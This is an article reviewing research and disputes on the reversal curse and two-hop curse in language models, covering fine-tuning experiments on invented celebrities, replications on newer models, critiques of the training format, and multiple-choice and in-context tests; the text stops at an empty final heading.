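# The reversal curse and the two-hop curse: replications and disputes over what they show

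## What the two findings claim and how a claim of this kind can be challenged

The reversal curse and the two-hop curse are two reported weaknesses in how large language models use facts learned in training. In the reversal curse, a model trained on a fact in one order fails to recall it when asked in the other order. In the two-hop curse, a model fails to combine two separately learned facts when it must answer without writing out intermediate steps. The findings drew attention largely because a person who knew the facts would do both tasks without effort. Researchers still disagree about how far each weakness extends and how much of it is an artifact of the experiments.

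### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Models that work this way, from left to right, are called autoregressive.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes this prediction as the source of both the model's grasp of language and its knowledge of the world. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. Developers mostly use it to turn a base model into a useful assistant, but researchers also use it to teach a model invented facts, which they make up so that the model cannot have met them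 before. Natural facts are real-world facts that the model learned in pretraining.

A language model might be trained on the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the title becomes a likely continuation of "Daphne Barrington is the director of". Training on this sentence never involves predicting the name from the title, because the title comes last.

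*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, though text in the prompt can still guide its answers. A model can therefore draw a fact either from its weights or in-context, that is, from the prompt. Both curses concern facts in the weights. If a user pastes the Barrington sentence into the prompt and then asks who directed the work, the model only has to reuse words from the prompt, so neither curse applies.

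In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so writing down a fact as a step brings it from the weights into the context. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers recently made significant gains with techniques that let systems use more computing power for intermediate steps. A test that forbids those steps therefore removes something many current systems rely on.

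### Scoring an answer

The most common score is exact match. The model generates an answer, usually by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected string. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the strict version, in which every token of the target must be the model's top choice at its position.

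The alternative is to skip the writing and read off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ after a question x, this is a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compares these two methods with multiple choice, in which the researcher computes the probability of several candidate answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

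The methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose that after the question about the director, the model assigns the name "Daphne Barrington" a probability of one in ten million before training and one in ten thousand afterwards. Exact match records a failure both times, although training has made the name a thousand times more likely. But a name that occurs hundreds of times in the training texts may become more likely after any question. The result should therefore be compared with a chance baseline, which is the score or probability that a random candidate answer would get, such as another name from the same training set. If the correct name does no better than the random one, the score is no evidence that the model has linked this description to this person.

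A model can get a multiple-choice question right by elimination, without knowing the fact being tested. Hangya and colleagues give the example of a question about which European country first abolished capital punishment, where the wrong options are an American football team, ballet and the number six.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the finding that a model trained on "A is B" "will not automatically generalize" to "B is A". Suppose a model is trained on a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model with the reversal curse can answer the forward question, "Who is Daphne Barrington?", which follows the order seen in training, but not the reverse question, "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"

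"The Reversal Curse" also gives a formal version. Let n be the correct name, d the description and nᵣ a random name. The curse holds when P(n | d) is no higher than P(nᵣ | d). This is a much stronger claim than that the model gets the answer wrong, because it rules out even a slight advantage for the correct name. An experiment that found a small advantage without any correct answers would contradict the formal version but not the everyday one.

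"A is B" is shorthand that can mislead, because swapping the two ends of a sentence does not always produce a valid inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the trained fact as A R B, where R is a relation, and requires the test to use the valid inverse relation, B R⁻¹ A. If R is "is the parent of", the inverse is "is the child of". "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not imply that any given director is Daphne Barrington, so a model that fails to draw that conclusion has not made a mistake.

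Berglund and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model to reverse a fact. The first is logical: if A and B are identical, their order cannot matter. They call this a simplification, because language models learn to predict what people write and not what is true. The second is statistical. People often state the same fact in both orders, so when one order appears in a text, the other is more likely to appear too. A model that had learned this regularity would give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. On this view the curse is a failure to learn a pattern in text, and it would count as a failure even if no one expected language models to do logic.

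### The two-hop curse

Suppose two invented facts with deliberately odd names: Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering where Russ's spouse was born takes two hops, the first from Russ to Hay and the second from Hay to Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

If a model is asked where Russ's spouse was born and writes "Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing", it has used a chain of thought. If it must reply immediately with only the city, it has to get from Russ to Showing internally, which is called latent reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model using a chain of thought first writes 1989 and then looks for that year's laureate, while a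 model using latent reasoning answers without writing the year.

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is evidence about combining facts only if the model has both facts. The test should therefore include the two single-hop questions, and preferably repeat the two-hop question with chain of thought allowed. If the same weights produce the right city only when the steps are written out, the model has both facts but fails to combine them without those steps. The two-hop curse, as defined here, also requires that the facts were learned from different training texts (separate-document training). If one text contains both facts (same-document training), it can link Russ and Showing directly.

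The two-hop curse matters in practice to AI safety researchers. If models have to write down their intermediate steps to reason, a human or another program can check those steps for problems.

### Three strengths of claim

When someone reports either curse, the report may mean any of the following:

1. The setup claim: this model failed when researchers trained and tested it in this way.
2. The default claim: ordinary training does not produce the generalization by default.
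3. The impossibility claim: models of this type cannot do it.

People switch from one claim on this list to another, often within a paragraph, and much of the argument about the curses is between people defending different claims. Berglund and colleagues' definition includes the word "automatically", which belongs to the default claim. They also acknowledge that a negative result is hard to prove, since some setting they never tried might avoid the curse.

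The impossibility claim is the easiest to refute, because one clean success is enough. Suppose a team changes the training recipe in some unusual way and finds that the same kind of model now correctly reverses facts it saw in only one order. The impossibility claim is then false, but the original model still failed in the original setup, and training without that change may still produce no reversal. A result reported as breaking the curse can therefore leave two of the three claims intact. Similarly, a single well-controlled case of latent two-hop reasoning refutes the claim that models cannot do it, but is little evidence of how often they do.

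Some cases are harder to classify. In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter asked why developers could not just reverse the text during pretraining. Another agreed that this would probably work but thought it sidestepped the interesting problem, since it amounts to adding "B is A" to the training data. Both can be right, because reversed text might be a good fix for developers even though the model would still not have inferred one order from the other.

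The default claim depends heavily on what "ordinary" means. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is ordinary in laboratory experiments but very unlike pretraining on trillions of words. Evidence from fine-tuning supports a claim about pretraining only if models acquire facts in much the same way in both, which also needs testing. The impossibility claim likewise depends on what "type" means. If a model that does not predict from left to right succeeds, that does not refute a claim about autoregressive models, though it gives a strong hint about the cause.

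### Four kinds of challenge

The most direct challenge is that the result does not replicate. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns against relying too heavily on single examples when judging what a model can do, and one failure in a chat window is a single example. Another team can rerun the experiment with new facts, new wording, a new random seed or a different model. If the failure disappears when only the seed changes, there is no consistent failure to explain.

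A critic may instead accept that the failure is real and repeatable but blame the training setup. The learning rate may have been wrong, or the facts may have appeared in too few phrasings. Using invented people may also have caused the failure, since a real person appears in many different contexts while Hay appears in only two facts. This challenge disputes the default claim but not the setup claim. A researcher can test it by changing the training, keeping the questions the same and seeing whether the failure goes away. Until someone does that, the artificiality of an experiment is only a reason for doubt.

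The test may also have missed knowledge that the model has. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the behavior observed on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who knows the material but fails the exam out of anxiety. They argue that a model can also have a capacity and still answer incorrectly, because the question format demands an unrelated skill, the model gets too little computation before it has to answer, or one internal process interferes with another. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns and treating its prompted replies as performance.

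This is a serious challenge to the reversal curse, and the formal definition answers only part of it. The definition already uses probabilities, so a critic has to find another form of question that reveals the link. Berglund and colleagues allow that a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it when prompted. The challenge applies less to the two-hop curse. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand for an immediate answer among the things that can mask a capacity, but the two-hop curse is a claim about immediate answers. Success with chain of thought does not refute it, because the definition already allows for that success.

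The last kind of challenge, which applies mainly to natural facts, attributes the result to the data rather than the model. A model may do worse on a question that starts from an obscure person than on one that starts from a celebrity because it has seen far more text about the celebrity, and not because of word order. The reversed question may also have several correct answers where the forward one has only one. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training set contains, so they cannot easily separate these explanations. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from real-world facts tentative for this reason.

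### The opposite error

Each of the four challenges is that a failure may be spurious, making a model look less capable than it is. A success can also be spurious, if the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut that skips the reasoning under test. For example, a pretraining corpus could contain a page about 1989 that mentions both Taylor Swift's birth and the Nobel laureate Camilo José Cela. A model trained on it could connect the two names directly and answer Evans's question without using the year. Evans picked an example that a model has probably not memorized, but concedes that researchers often do not know for sure. The shortcut for reversal is even simpler, because the training data may already contain the fact in the reverse order.

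*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single test result, whether a pass or a failure, does not prove that a model has or lacks a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply this caution far more readily to passes than to failures.

Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Teaching a model invented facts in separate documents rules out memorized answers and most shortcuts, but if the model fails, critics can argue that fine-tuning taught the facts badly. Natural facts come from realistic training, but a researcher who cannot inspect that training may be unable to say why the model got an answer right or wrong.

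## Fine-tuning on invented facts in one order

### Ninety invented celebrities

In the experiment that gave the reversal curse its name, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description meant to fit nobody else, and sorted them at random into three groups of 30. For one group, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. For another, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The remaining 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that facts of this sort can be reversed. The researchers never tested the model on those 30.

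Every training document was one short sentence about one celebrity. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, because the same researchers had found earlier that paraphrases help a model generalize from fine-tuning. The paraphrases never swapped the name and the description. The training set had 3,600 sentences in total.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and trained each size three times with different random seeds. They then asked about the name-first and description-first facts in both orders, using wordings that the model had not seen in training. The largest model got these exact-match scores:

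| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Accuracy was lower on name-first facts (50.0%) than on description-first facts (96.7%) mainly because a name-first fact requires the model to reproduce a whole description, which is harder to match exactly than a name. The difference has little to do with the reversal curse.

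The 0.0% score is below the 3.3% a model would get by answering each description with a random pick from the 30 correct names. The training data included many descriptions followed by names, but only names from the other two groups, so the model probably answered with those.

For each name-first fact, Berglund and colleagues also gave the model the description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs with either of two statistical tests. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000.

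Tests on only 30 facts could miss a slight advantage for the correct name, but the results show no sign of one. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. All the runs used the same 30 facts, so this difference may be due to the particular names used.

The probabilities are also evidence against a more charitable reading of the failure, that the models were being cautious. When Berglund and colleagues posted their introduction on LessWrong, a commenter called Portia suggested that a model cannot easily tell from grammar which uses of "is" are reversible, so it might be justifiably cautious about reversing a sentence. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, replied that a cautious model would still make the name somewhat more probable, and these models did not. Another author argued that even a relation with no neat inverse shows that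 two things are related. If A mothered B, for example, sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely. The fine-tuned models did not learn even this loose association.

### Reversed instructions

A problem with the celebrity experiment is that the two directions require different kinds of answer. Experiment 3 in the same paper avoids this by keeping the final question the same and changing only the order in which the model learned the material.

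The training data consisted of instructions for answering questions. For a question about a favorite childhood book, for example, the required answer was *Charlotte's Web*. One dataset used the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The test was to ask the question and see whether the model gave the required answer.

Each dataset had instructions for 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included a demonstration, with the question followed by the right answer. Berglund and colleagues tested the models on the other 100, which appeared only as instructions. They fine-tuned three sizes of Llama-1, a family of models from Meta, with five random seeds each. Every size scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7% when they put the answer first.

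Even the 7% accuracy is probably luck, because the answers suit their questions and a model that repeats an answer it learned for a similar question will sometimes be right. With longer training, accuracy varied between 0% and 7% with no consistent upward trend.

The 1,000 demonstrations showed how an answer-first instruction turns into a question followed by its answer, but the model did not apply this pattern to the remaining 100 pairs. So it is hard to blame the failure on a lack of information about what the test required.

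### Variations that did not help

Berglund and colleagues were looking for a counterexample to their own finding and tried several ways to produce one:

- They swept 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights) on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.
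- They included the facts in both orders described above.
- They enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each, about 40,000 documents in all. In a single run of the smallest GPT-3, forward accuracy was 99.9% for description-first facts and 9.8% for name-first facts. Reverse accuracy was 0.0% for both.
- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short string of artificial inputs that sits in front of the prompt.

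Model size made no difference either. The largest GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest and was no better at reversal.

This is good evidence that the failure does not depend on one particular setting, but weaker evidence about pretraining, which none of the variations tested. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Max H argued that the experiment exposes a limit of fine-tuning and not of the model, because a large pretrained model has already learned that the sensible answer to "Who is Daphne Barrington?" is that she is nobody in particular. Fine-tuning has to overcome that habit as well as teach the new fact. Max H predicted that order would matter much less, and perhaps not at all, if a strong model met the same facts during pretraining. Evans expected pretraining to give a similar result, and more fine-tuning experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

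Max H and Evans also disagreed about the one-sentence documents. Max H thought a longer passage might help, such as one that names Barrington's film and then says what else "she" directed, because the model would see a reference to Barrington after the title. Evans replied that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" already contains both orders, so the curse would not apply to it. Max H objected that "she" is not the name. Either way, ordinary prose about a person refers to them repeatedly, so facts that occur strictly in one order must be much rarer there than in this dataset. Berglund and colleagues similarly expect that large and varied pretraining data often repeats useful facts in different orders and so masks the curse.

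### Mayne's critique

In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, a blog post published two months after the paper, Andrew Mayne (2023) blamed how the researchers had formatted their training data.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3 took each training example in two parts, a prompt and a completion. Berglund and colleagues split their sentences between the two, with "Daphne Barrington was" as the prompt and the rest as the completion. A fine-tuning service can be set to ignore errors on the prompt and train the model only to predict the completion. With that setting, a model would not be trained to produce the name "Daphne Barrington", so a later failure to produce it would not be surprising.

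Mayne fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a newer model, on a statement about an invented book by Tom Cruise. He left the training prompt empty and put the whole sentence in the completion. He reported that the model could then recall the fact in reverse.

One of the paper's authors replied in the LessWrong thread that they had trained on the prompt as well as the completion. The paper's appendix confirms this for the hyperparameter sweep and the enlarged dataset, though the author conceded that they could have made it more prominent. If the model learns from both parts, moving the name between them should change very little.

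Daniel Paleka, a commenter, first summarized Mayne's post as a change in what the model trains on. He later withdrew that part of his summary, saying he no longer understood what difference the new format made. He also noted that outsiders cannot check what OpenAI's fine-tuning does and that the company could change it at any time, which might make two experiments with the same data incomparable.

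Mayne had also changed the name, which may explain his result. As Paleka understood Mayne's post, the method worked for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne, one of the invented celebrities. If he is right, the format cannot be the whole explanation, because it was the same for both names. But Paleka found the post unclear and advised against strong conclusions until someone had replicated it.

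A famous name could make the difference in at least two ways. "Tom Cruise" appeared very often in GPT-3.5's pretraining data, in many contexts, which may have made it easier for the model to associate a new fact with the name. In that case, Mayne found a real exception to the curse. The author who replied to Paleka suggested instead that Mayne, by training on a single name, may have only made the model more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question.

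### A control for the single-name problem

The original celebrity experiment guarded against this confound by comparing the correct name with a random one from the same training set. An experiment with a single name doesn't allow that comparison, so the alternative is to keep the name fixed and change the description.

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on the statement that Tom Cruise wrote an invented novel called *The Salt Ledger*. The control is another invented novel, *Winter in Tin*, which never appears in training. Before training, the model assigns the name "Tom Cruise" a probability of 0.1% as the author of each book. After training, the experimenter asks about both books again. The table shows three possible outcomes, with illustrative numbers.

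| Effect of the training | P(Cruise) for *The Salt Ledger* | P(Cruise) for *Winter in Tin* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name became likelier everywhere | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| The model linked the name to the taught book | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Some of each | 60% | 12% | 5 |

An experimenter who asked only about *The Salt Ledger* would see a correct answer in all three cases and might report that the model had escaped the reversal curse. The ratio separates the cases. In a real experiment the two probabilities would rarely start out equal, so the quantity to report is the change in the log of the ratio. Let n be the name, d the taught description and u the unrelated one:

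link = log [P(n | d) / P(n | u)] after training − log [P(n | d) / P(n | u)] before training

With natural logarithms, the three rows give links of 0, about 6.4 and about 1.6. A positive link means training tied the name to this description more than to the other one.

The unrelated description used as a control should be about another novel. If it were about a pastry chef, a model that had only learned to connect Cruise with novels would pass, because it would name him for any novel but not for a pastry chef. Preferably, the test would use a dozen other novels, in case the model happens to associate one of the titles with him.

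Berglund and colleagues had used this control in their prompt-tuning experiment. They taught the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 one fact, that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", in 30 wordings. They then measured how well the model predicted her name after the correct description and after descriptions of other celebrities. Averaged over ten random seeds, the results were very similar, so the model had not linked her name to her film. The experiment shows that the control is practical, but it does not settle Mayne's case, because Barrington is an invented name and prompt tuning on Llama-1 is very different from OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5. Settling it would require repeating the comparison on Mayne's model with both a famous name and an invented one.

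### Repeats on newer models

Some newer models than GPT-3 and Llama-1 also show the failure. At least two teams have reused the original celebrity dataset. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on it, and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) tests the same idea on husbands and wives and on parents and children, with a small Llama 3.2 model. In all three papers, ordinary fine-tuning left reverse accuracy at or near zero.

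| Repeat | Kept from the original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues | The celebrities, paraphrases, some facts in both orders, exact match | A task instruction before each document, extra practice at producing the names, up to 16 attempts per question |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | The celebrities, some facts in both orders | A small open model, with other datasets for comparison |
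| *Identity Bridge* | Training in one order only, then a test in the other | Family relations between two named people, in question form |

The first two teams share an author and a connection to Google DeepMind, so they are not fully independent of each other, but neither includes anyone from the original paper.

The extra practice that Chaudhry and colleagues added is the most useful of these changes because it addresses the worry behind Mayne's critique, that a model might fail in reverse only because it has never learned to produce the names. They trained Gemini to output names drawn at random from the 120 in their version of the dataset, with no description in front, so it practiced producing every name. It still failed on the reversed questions, and taking 16 attempts at each did not improve the score, although random guessing among the 120 names would find the right one within 16 attempts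 about one time in eight. As with GPT-3, the model had probably learned which names follow descriptions and kept giving those.

In the *Identity Bridge* experiment, each fact links two names, so the failure cannot come from a mismatch between a short name and a long description. The model learned the forward facts with zero training error, but its reverse accuracy did not change. Reverse accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training data also included questions whose answer is the person they ask about, such as one asking for the name of Bob. This result counts against the claim that models cannot learn to reverse facts, but not against the claim that they fail to do so by default.

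Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same failure with nonsense words. They trained a model on comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and included reversed versions of 40% of them. The model scored near zero on reversed versions of the rest.

Their work also bears on an objection from the LessWrong thread that someone who had heard thousands of people say "A is B", and nobody say "B is A", might reasonably conclude that people don't say the reverse. On this view, a model that fails to reverse the facts has learned correctly from lopsided data. Adding other facts in both orders does not fully answer the objection, because the tested facts still appear dozens of times in one order only. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the celebrity facts to a different kind of model, one that learns by filling in blanks, it answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, so one-sided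 data does not by itself teach a model to avoid the reverse.

All the repeats share a weakness of the original, its small size. Chaudhry and colleagues tested 30 names, as Berglund and colleagues had, which is enough to tell 0% from 50% but not from 2%. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a replacement set with 5,000 training and 500 test examples, built because the original had so few. Its two versions ask for the same name from the same description and differ only in the order of the name and description in the training sentence, so the comparison is also cleaner than the original.

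Current models often write a chain of thought before they answer, and Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether this helps. They fine-tuned Gemini on a few examples of good reasoning written by another model, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This model did better than one trained with plain fine-tuning, but its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, and it did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

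One of its successful answers shows where the improvement came from. Asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model names one invented celebrity after another and recalls what each is known for. It rules out Cassidy Hammond, who designed a floating city, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards. Each step goes from a name to a description, the order the model saw in training. The method fails if the model never names the right person or recalls a description incorrectly. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that thinking does not enable a model to invert a fact directly. The model instead gained a way to search through the facts it could already recall forwards.

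## Changing the test instead of the training

The experiments with invented celebrities mostly asked a model to produce a missing name or description given only the question. A model that fails this test may lack the reversed fact, or it may have the fact but be unable to retrieve it. These possibilities are hard to tell apart by changing the training, so several teams have kept the training the same and changed the question.

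### The same facts as multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the original celebrity data, leaving out the celebrities whose facts appear in both orders. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. They learned to predict every token of each sentence, including the names at the start, so Mayne's worry about untrained prompts does not apply.

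Each question had an open-ended version and a multiple-choice version with four options, all taken from the same group of celebrities. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Random guessing on the multiple-choice version would score 25%.

| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward (name given) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse (description given) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
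| Description first | Forward (description given) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse (name given) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. This is looser than exact match, and a score of a few percent may reflect only common words that appear in both the response and the answer.

The open-ended questions reproduce the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, the curse seems to vanish for name-first facts, since the models do about equally well in both directions. But on description-first facts they do little better than guessing in either direction, even on forward questions that they answer almost perfectly without options. Asked without options who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answers Uriah Hawthorne. When his name is one of four options, it picks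 Leona Hargrove.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in two models with 70 billion parameters. They also found it with invented novels, where models answered multiple-choice questions correctly only if the training sentence put the title before the plot.

### Thinking bias

They propose that a model answering a question about people starts from a name and recalls facts about that name, even when the question starts from a description. They call this tendency thinking bias. It would explain the odd results on description-first facts. Training on those facts teaches the model to go from a description to a name, so a model that starts from the names has nothing to recall.

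To test the idea, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and counted how often a name was the subject of that fact. When a question gave a description and offered names as options, the models made a name the subject 82–97% of the time for name-first facts and 71–89% of the time for description-first facts. Without any fine-tuning, the same models made a name the subject 91–98% of the time for real celebrities, although the researchers had checked that the models could name each celebrity from the description alone.

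What a model writes is imperfect evidence of how it reaches an answer. In one response, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him. It started from a name, as the theory predicts, but it had invented the fact. Writing a fact down also made the four models worse at reversed questions about name-first facts, with accuracy falling from 65–72% to 33–60%. Perhaps a model that has to write one fact chooses a name before checking the others.

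Lin and colleagues also used a saliency score, which estimates how strongly each earlier token affects the answer, to examine two Llama 2 models. In the middle and later layers, names had more effect than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options. The difference in length doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers gave the celebrities names about as long as their descriptions, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third", multiple choice still worked only for name-first facts.

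The bias may come from pretraining data. Lin and colleagues found that the name was the subject in 76.9% of a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name. They see a strong causal link, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so their evidence is correlational. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) suggests a more general account, not specific to names, in which reasoning is easier for a model in the direction with lower conditional entropy, meaning the one that leaves less uncertainty about what comes next.

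Attempts to remove the bias mostly failed:

- Training for 20 passes through the description-first data instead of 3 left multiple-choice accuracy near chance.
- Adding a new group of description-first celebrities, together with solved multiple-choice questions about them, helped on questions about the new group but not on questions about the original one. Worked reasoning in the solved questions made no difference to this.
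- Training two Llama 2 models to fill in blanks, with access to the text on both sides, raised their open scores on reversed name-first facts from 0.3% and 2.2% to 92.1% and 87.9%. Multiple-choice accuracy on description-first facts stayed between 24.5% and 33.2%.

The blank-filling training did much less for description-first facts, where the open reverse scores were only 5.3% and 25.7%. The models still could not reliably get from the names in those facts to their descriptions, which they would need to do if they start from names. Thinking bias and the reversal curse may therefore be connected, even though the training improved only one of them.

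### Working through four candidates

A multiple-choice question can be easier than an open one because the prompt contains the answer. Suppose a model has learned the name-first fact about Daphne Barrington and is asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". One version of this question in the experiment listed Daphne Barrington, Mallory Blackwood, Fallon Huxley and Cora Bellingham as choices.

The model can take each name, recall forwards what that person is known for, and compare the result with the description in the question. If the four names are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each name nᵢ, given the description d:

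P(nᵢ | d) = P(d | nᵢ) / [P(d | n₁) + P(d | n₂) + P(d | n₃) + P(d | n₄)]

Every term on the right runs from a name to a description. With illustrative numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | P(d \| name) after name-first training | P(d \| name) after description-first training |
|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington | 40% | 0.1% |
| Mallory Blackwood | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fallon Huxley | 0.1% | 0.1% |
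| Cora Bellingham | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Resulting probability of Barrington | 99% | 25% |

After name-first training, the model can answer a reversed question without any link from the film to Barrington. After description-first training, nothing distinguishes the four names, so the model has to guess. Real models scored well below 99% on name-first facts, so they presumably do something noisier than this calculation, but their results follow the same pattern.

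An open question has no list of names, so the same method would require the model to produce Barrington's name, and those of the other candidates, before checking them. A printed phone book has the same limitation. Someone with a number and four possible names can find the owner by looking up each name, even though the book isn't sorted by number.

Lin and colleagues regard the success on name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are the same. They consider the objection that a model might simply pick the name it saw most often alongside the description. They answer it well by pointing out that names and descriptions appear together just as often in the description-first data, where the models fail.

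The same comparison is also a problem for their own conclusion. A model that had learned that A and B are the same could go from B to A whichever came first in training, so it would have a usable link from Uriah Hawthorne to "Abyssal Melodies". Thinking bias explains the failure on description-first facts only if that link is missing or very weak, which is the reversal curse. The multiple-choice success is therefore better described as answering a reversed question with forward knowledge, which is still useful in practice, for example when a search tool supplies a list of candidates.

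### Hiding the candidates

If the model depends on seeing the names, it should fail when researchers compare the same kind of candidates without showing them to it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the celebrity facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted it with a description that didn't list the candidate names, and compared the probabilities it gave to four names as continuations, one correct and three random.

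Accuracy after plain fine-tuning was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model tended to choose names it had learned to produce after descriptions, as GPT-3 probably did. The wrong options could include such names because some celebrities appeared in both orders in the training data. The near-zero score therefore exaggerates the failure. If all four names had come from the name-first group, the score would more likely have been near chance, since the GPT-3 models gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

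Models scored near zero when the candidate names were hidden and 65–78% when they were visible. The two experiments also used different models and wrong answers, so the visibility of the names may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would use a single fine-tuned model and the same four names, visible in one condition and hidden in the other.

### Facts in the prompt

Another way to change the test is to put the fact in the prompt instead of the weights. Berglund and colleagues did this with the celebrities, using GPT-3 models that had not been fine-tuned. Each prompt contained three solved examples, then a new fact in one order and a question about it in the reverse order. They tested four model sizes in both orders. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and 96.67% in the eighth, which involved the smallest model.

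So even a small model can reverse a sentence in its prompt, which rules out the explanation that models do not understand the reversed question. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled training on a knowledge graph, a structured collection of entities and relations. It attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text rather than to a poor grasp of inverse relations.

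The GPT-3 test was easy because the prompt held only one fact that could answer the question. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the entire celebrity training set in Gemini's prompt, so the model had to find the right person among all the others. It still scored close to 100% on the reversed questions, compared with near zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences.

They also built two datasets from nonsense words. One contained 100 comparisons like the one about femp and glon, each repeated in ten training examples. The model had to choose between the correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp", and the contradictory version with "more". Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may partly explain the smaller margin, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the model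 considerably worse at using a long prompt.

For the other, richer dataset, Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about it. Plain fine-tuning on these articles did produce some reversal above chance, without any names or options in the prompt.

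This is an exception to the claim that fine-tuning never yields a correct reversal, but it may not involve reversing a fact. The researchers use real words to illustrate another route to the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, and the association between wings and birds could lead it to "eagles are a type of bird". This route isn't available for the invented celebrities, because the training data contains only one fact about each. Real people and things have many related facts, so such indirect support is probably common in pretraining, and it makes a correct answer harder to interpret.

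### Training on the model's own inferences

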